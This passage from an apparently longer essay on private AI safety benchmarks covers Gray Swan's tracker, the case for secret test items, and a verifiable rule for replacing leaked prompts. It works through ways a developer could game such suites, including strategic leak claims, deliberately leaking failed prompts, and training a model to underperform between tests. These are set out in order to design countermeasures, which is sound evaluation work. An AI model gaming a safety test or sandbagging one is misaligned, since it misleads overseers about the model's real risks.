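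These gaps may have innocent explanations. Gray Swan may have introduced some benchmarks after it tested the older models, and some may suit only agents. It could still have kept its promise to publish every result if it didn't run the other tests. But outsiders can't tell from a missing result whether Gray Swan never ran the test or ran it and withheld the score. The company could at least state which it was by publishing a grid of all 78 models and 17 benchmarks, with "not run" or "withheld" in the empty cells. A public log, with an entry made before each run started, would let outsiders check.

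Other claims are easier to test. Anyone can compare the list of reports with the models that companies have released. The tracker's charts and data are free to copy, so outsiders can save them and look for later changes. A public changelog records the changes Gray Swan has announced. Outsiders can disprove the claim that items are private by finding a leaked item, but they can't confirm it.

The tracker's attacks may be less secret than its other items. Gray Swan gathers attacks for its tests through public competitions, in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. The competitors know the attacks they wrote. If a model ran on its developer's servers, the developer also received the attacks sent to it.

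Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the companies it tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers model developers independent findings to cite in their model cards. The tracker's latest changelog entry adds results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that uses one of Gray Swan's products. The same entry adds a credit on the reward hacking benchmark for Meta, which also makes AI models. The tracker links to an independence policy and lets readers report errors, but when the items are private, readers can't check whether a customer got easier questions.

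### Which parts to keep private

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules that turn answers into a score. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

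Their argument for secrecy comes from a review of earlier economic models, with no new model or experiment. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), an evaluator says it will choose at random between two ways of weighting several measures, so the person being evaluated has to spread their effort across all of them. This can work better than any fully open scheme if that person dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about their own strengths. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can't predict which hazards will count most has more reason to address all of them.

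Ghalme and colleagues (2021), cited by Truong and colleagues, found that keeping a rule secret can also lead to less accurate decisions than publishing it, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. A developer that guesses wrong about what a secret safety suite tests may work on the wrong problem.

The rest of the evidence is five case studies, including America's SAT exam, NIST's face recognition tests and Chatbot Arena. The SAT keeps its live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Because AI test questions are exposed more easily than exam questions, Truong and colleagues conclude that owners must keep renewing private content. The cases illustrate this recommendation, but they don't measure whether suites that follow it give more accurate scores.

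Private content can include the pass mark. Truong and colleagues distinguish between a pass mark that is hidden and one that the evaluator hasn't yet decided. A commitment, such as a PRML manifest, lets the evaluator prove that the pass mark was already decided and only hidden.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) takes a similar position, and adds that a secret suite without independent oversight is vulnerable to capture by the companies whose models it tests. It recommends keeping items secret while they are in use, but publishing who governs the suite, how people write the items, how the owner tests for leaks and its rule for retiring items.

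### A replacement rule that outsiders can check

A suite's owner can build such a rule from the tools in earlier sections. Suppose the owner writes 3,000 prompts for a suite that uses 1,000 at a time.

1. **Commit to the reserve at the start.** Before any model takes the test, the owner commits to all 3,000 prompts under one registered name. A later beacon value selects the 1,000 active prompts, and the other 2,000 become the reserve.
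2. **Name the triggers.** The owner publishes the events that retire a prompt. These could be that an audit revealed it, that a copy appeared in public, that a model recited it from memory or that a developer under test received it in plain text. A surprising score is not a trigger.
3. **Give notice, then draw.** The owner logs the positions of the retired prompts, the trigger and the evidence. A beacon value that comes out after the notice selects replacements from the same hazard category.
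4. **Open the retired prompts.** The owner reveals them with their salts, so that auditors can check them against the original commitment. They keep their numbers and their past results.
5. **Report old and new prompts separately.** Every result names the notices that were in force at the time.

The original commitment covers the reserve, so the commitment's top value never changes. Anyone can use the notices and the beacon values to work out which positions were active on a given date. When the reserve runs out, the owner has to start a new suite under a new name.

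Some retired prompts will be too dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, supports withholding details that could enable misuse or undermine an evaluation. The owner could open such prompts to an auditor bound to secrecy and publish only the prompts' positions in the suite.

Evidence of a leak may also be inconclusive. Angulo and colleagues want contamination reports to include "unknown" as a possible answer. An owner could mark a prompt as suspect, keep it in the count, and also report the result without it.

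The last trigger would use up the reserve quickly, because a developer that runs the test on its own servers receives all 1,000 prompts. The reserve would then cover only two more tests of that developer's models. The owner could keep a separate list of exposed prompts for each developer, since a prompt that one company has logged may still be new to another. Running the model in an enclave would save even more prompts.

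Reporting results for old and new prompts separately matters because a combined score can hide a leak. Suppose the highest failure rate allowed is 3%, and a model that has learned the old prompts fails 2% of them but 5% of new ones. The model can still pass overall if enough of the prompts are old.

| Prompts replaced | Failures on old prompts | Failures on new prompts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
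| 100 | 18 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 2.3%, a pass |
| 500 | 10 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 3.5%, a fail |

With only 100 new prompts, five failures could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 580 old and 580 new prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual significance threshold. Replacing prompts in large batches therefore reveals more than replacing a few at a time. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, has a smaller private leaderboard, updated monthly with sets of 140 questions written from newly published case reports. If a model answered about half of them correctly, its score would have to change by about 12 points between sets to stand out from chance, so the comparison could reveal a large leak but not a small one.

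The gap between scores on older and newer items is sometimes obvious. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If the problems were equally hard, ten successes would all fall among the older ones by chance about once in 185,000 times.

Closely matching results on old and new items are reassuring, though they can't rule out every leak. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on its public and private items, and the two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public items than on the private ones. But such a comparison could miss a leak that helped every model equally if the method estimated each set's difficulty from the same models' answers, because the leaked items would look easier.

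A gap may also mean that the new prompts are harder. The owner can check this with an open model downloaded before the leak, since its weights can't have changed. If that model also fails more of the new prompts than the old ones, difficulty explains at least part of the gap. AILuminate already includes an older open model, OLMo 1.0, as a control, although MLCommons chose it mainly to show how difficult the test is.

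### A developer that gains from declaring a leak

Suppose a model fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts, and its developer claims that 25 of those 50 had leaked. The owner accepts the claim and draws 25 replacements with a randomness beacon. The model's pass rate would rise from 95% to about 97%, even though the draw was fair, because the developer chose which prompts to remove.

The owner could make this harder by not telling the developer which prompts its model failed. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, reports only summary statistics so that developers can't target specific tasks. A developer that named 25 prompts blindly would remove only one or two failures on average. But if the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer has the prompts and answers and can grade the answers itself.

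For a refusal suite, the rule can be that a failure always counts, even if the prompt had leaked. Seeing a prompt in advance could help a model refuse it, so the developer can hardly use a leak to excuse a harmful answer. Retiring the prompt therefore affects only later tests.

The developer might then prepare for the next test by posting the 25 failed prompts on a forum under a false name. Because the leak would be real and the evidence sound, the owner would have to retire those prompts. To counter this, the owner should retire every prompt that developer had received, in this case all 1,000. If the model still fails 5% of comparable prompts, it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing a completely new set.

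This protects the result but uses up half the reserve, and a developer could make the suite unusable by repeating the trick. The rule should therefore specify in advance that if the reserve runs out, the last verdict stands, and the developer pays for new prompts if it wants another test.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may fairly complain that leaked questions made its model fail. In the earlier example, a model's score on questions about making weapons rose from 30% to 44% after 200 of the 1,000 questions leaked with their answers. If the limit were 35%, the leak would have made the model fail. The test's owner should retire the 200 leaked questions and give the model 200 new ones. A model that can really answer 30% of such questions should get about 60 right, while one that can answer 44% should get about 88. Chance alone is unlikely to make one score like the other.

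Until the new result arrives, the higher score should stand, so that the developer can't get the model cleared for release just by claiming a leak. The developer must also submit weights with the same hash for the second test. Otherwise it could train the model to do worse on such questions in the meantime, and the low score would look like proof of the leak.
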